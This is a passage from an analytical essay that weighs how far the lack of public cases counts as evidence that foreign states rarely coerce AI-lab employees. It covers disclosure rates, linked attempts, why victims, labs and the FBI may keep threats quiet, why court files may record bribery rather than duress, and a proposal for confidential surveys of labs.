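Suppose a reader initially thinks that five coercion attempts and fifty are equally likely. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the absence of any public case should reduce her probability for fifty from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the chance is only 1 per cent, her probability should fall only to about 39 per cent. If she considers these two disclosure rates equally likely, it should fall to about 28 per cent. The absence of public cases is therefore evidence against frequent coercion, but its strength depends mainly on how likely an attempt is to become public, which nobody knows.

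Measuring the share of coercion attempts that become public would require knowing the total number of attempts, including hidden ones, and the two sides disagree about that total. Rates from other crimes can't be used instead, because those crimes may be easier to detect. Ding's bosses could find his uploads in a log, but a threat made in Mara's parents' kitchen leaves no trace on her lab's computers.

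The rate can be split into steps. To use invented figures, if 30 per cent of threatened employees tell their lab or the FBI, and a third of those reports lead to a public case or news story, the rate is 10 per cent. If only half of those public accounts mention the threat, the rate falls to 5 per cent, and the chance that fifty attempts all stay hidden rises from 0.005 to 0.08.

The rate can also change over time. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it. A White House official told The New York Times that the administration had taken other measures to protect American research. Still, if fewer investigators are looking for theft, the lack of new cases is weaker evidence that theft is rare.

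Some cases may not have surfaced yet. Nearly two years passed between Ding's first uploads and his indictment. Tromblay describes a longer delay in exposing Chinese hacking. After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2015 to stop stealing commercial secrets online, the security company FireEye counted fewer than ten break-ins by Chinese government-backed hackers by mid-2016, down from 60 in early 2013. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might only have become stealthier. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence personnel over a campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018, so some hacking had continued throughout the apparent decline.

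### Attempts that share the same secret

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. A single intelligence service might run most of them using the same officers and methods. If one victim tells the FBI, investigators may find the others by tracing the officer's contacts, but all of the attempts may stay hidden if nobody reports one.

In an extreme case, suppose the attempts could be revealed only by one defector, who has a 10 per cent chance of revealing all fifty. Each attempt still has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, but the chance that all fifty stay hidden is now 90 per cent instead of half a per cent. The true chance is probably somewhere between these two figures, because victims would decide for themselves whether to report, even if the same officer had threatened them all.

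When attempts are linked in this way, a long period without public cases is weaker evidence that coercion is rare. A single confirmed case would be more alarming, because it might lead investigators to a group of victims.

### Who would make a threat public

Reporting a threat can put relatives at risk, and some employees also distrust the authorities. An employee who has already complied would also have to confess to a serious offence when reporting the threat. Someone who refused can report it more safely, so the attempts that become public may tend to be the ones that failed.

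Her employer may not want publicity either. Customers trust labs with confidential data and might leave if a lab announced that a foreign state had pressured one of its engineers. A lab might also keep quiet to protect her, since a news story could provoke the officials who control her father's pension.

The FBI has its own reasons for secrecy. If Mara reports the first visit, agents may ask her to keep talking to the officer so that they can learn what he wants, which would work only while it stayed secret. Even after the operation ended, there might be nobody to prosecute, because the officer who threatened her parents is in China, beyond the reach of an American court, and Mara has committed no crime. A successful defence against coercion could therefore produce no public case.

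Figures on American defence contractors show that the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of spying attempts. The agency that protects the contractors received just over 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in its latest annual count, down from about 32,000, according to IANS. But the number of incidents it identified in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology rose from just over 2,700 to roughly 2,900.

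### Why a court file may show money instead of fear

Suppose Mara gives in, the service pays her $50,000 to keep her cooperating, and investigators catch her. Her bank statements show the payment, and the lab's logs show which files she opened. The threat was an official's polite remark about her father's health, and the only witnesses are her parents, who are still in China. Prosecutors would find it much easier to argue that she acted out of greed than out of fear.

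Prosecutors would also have little reason to investigate the threat. To convict someone of economic espionage, they have to prove that the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, but they don't have to prove why the person wanted to help it. A defendant can plead duress, but American courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to escape it, so the loss of a pension would not qualify. The defendant's lawyer might advise her to mention the threat only when asking for a shorter sentence, or to leave it out to protect her parents.

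This means that some cases recorded as bribery may have involved coercion, but not that most did. Defendants facing long prison sentences have a strong incentive to mention any threat that might earn them sympathy, as the two men in the Navy case did. Ding went through an 11-day trial and then sought an acquittal, but no claim that China had threatened his family appears in the published accounts of his case. If coercion were very common among convicted spies, we would expect more of them to report it.

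Confidential reports from the labs would be better evidence than court files. An independent body could ask every lab how many of its employees had reported threats against themselves or their relatives, and publish only the total to avoid identifying victims. The total would omit employees who had told nobody. But if the labs' security teams had received dozens of such reports, the sceptics would be wrong about how often states try coercion, even if there were no public cases.
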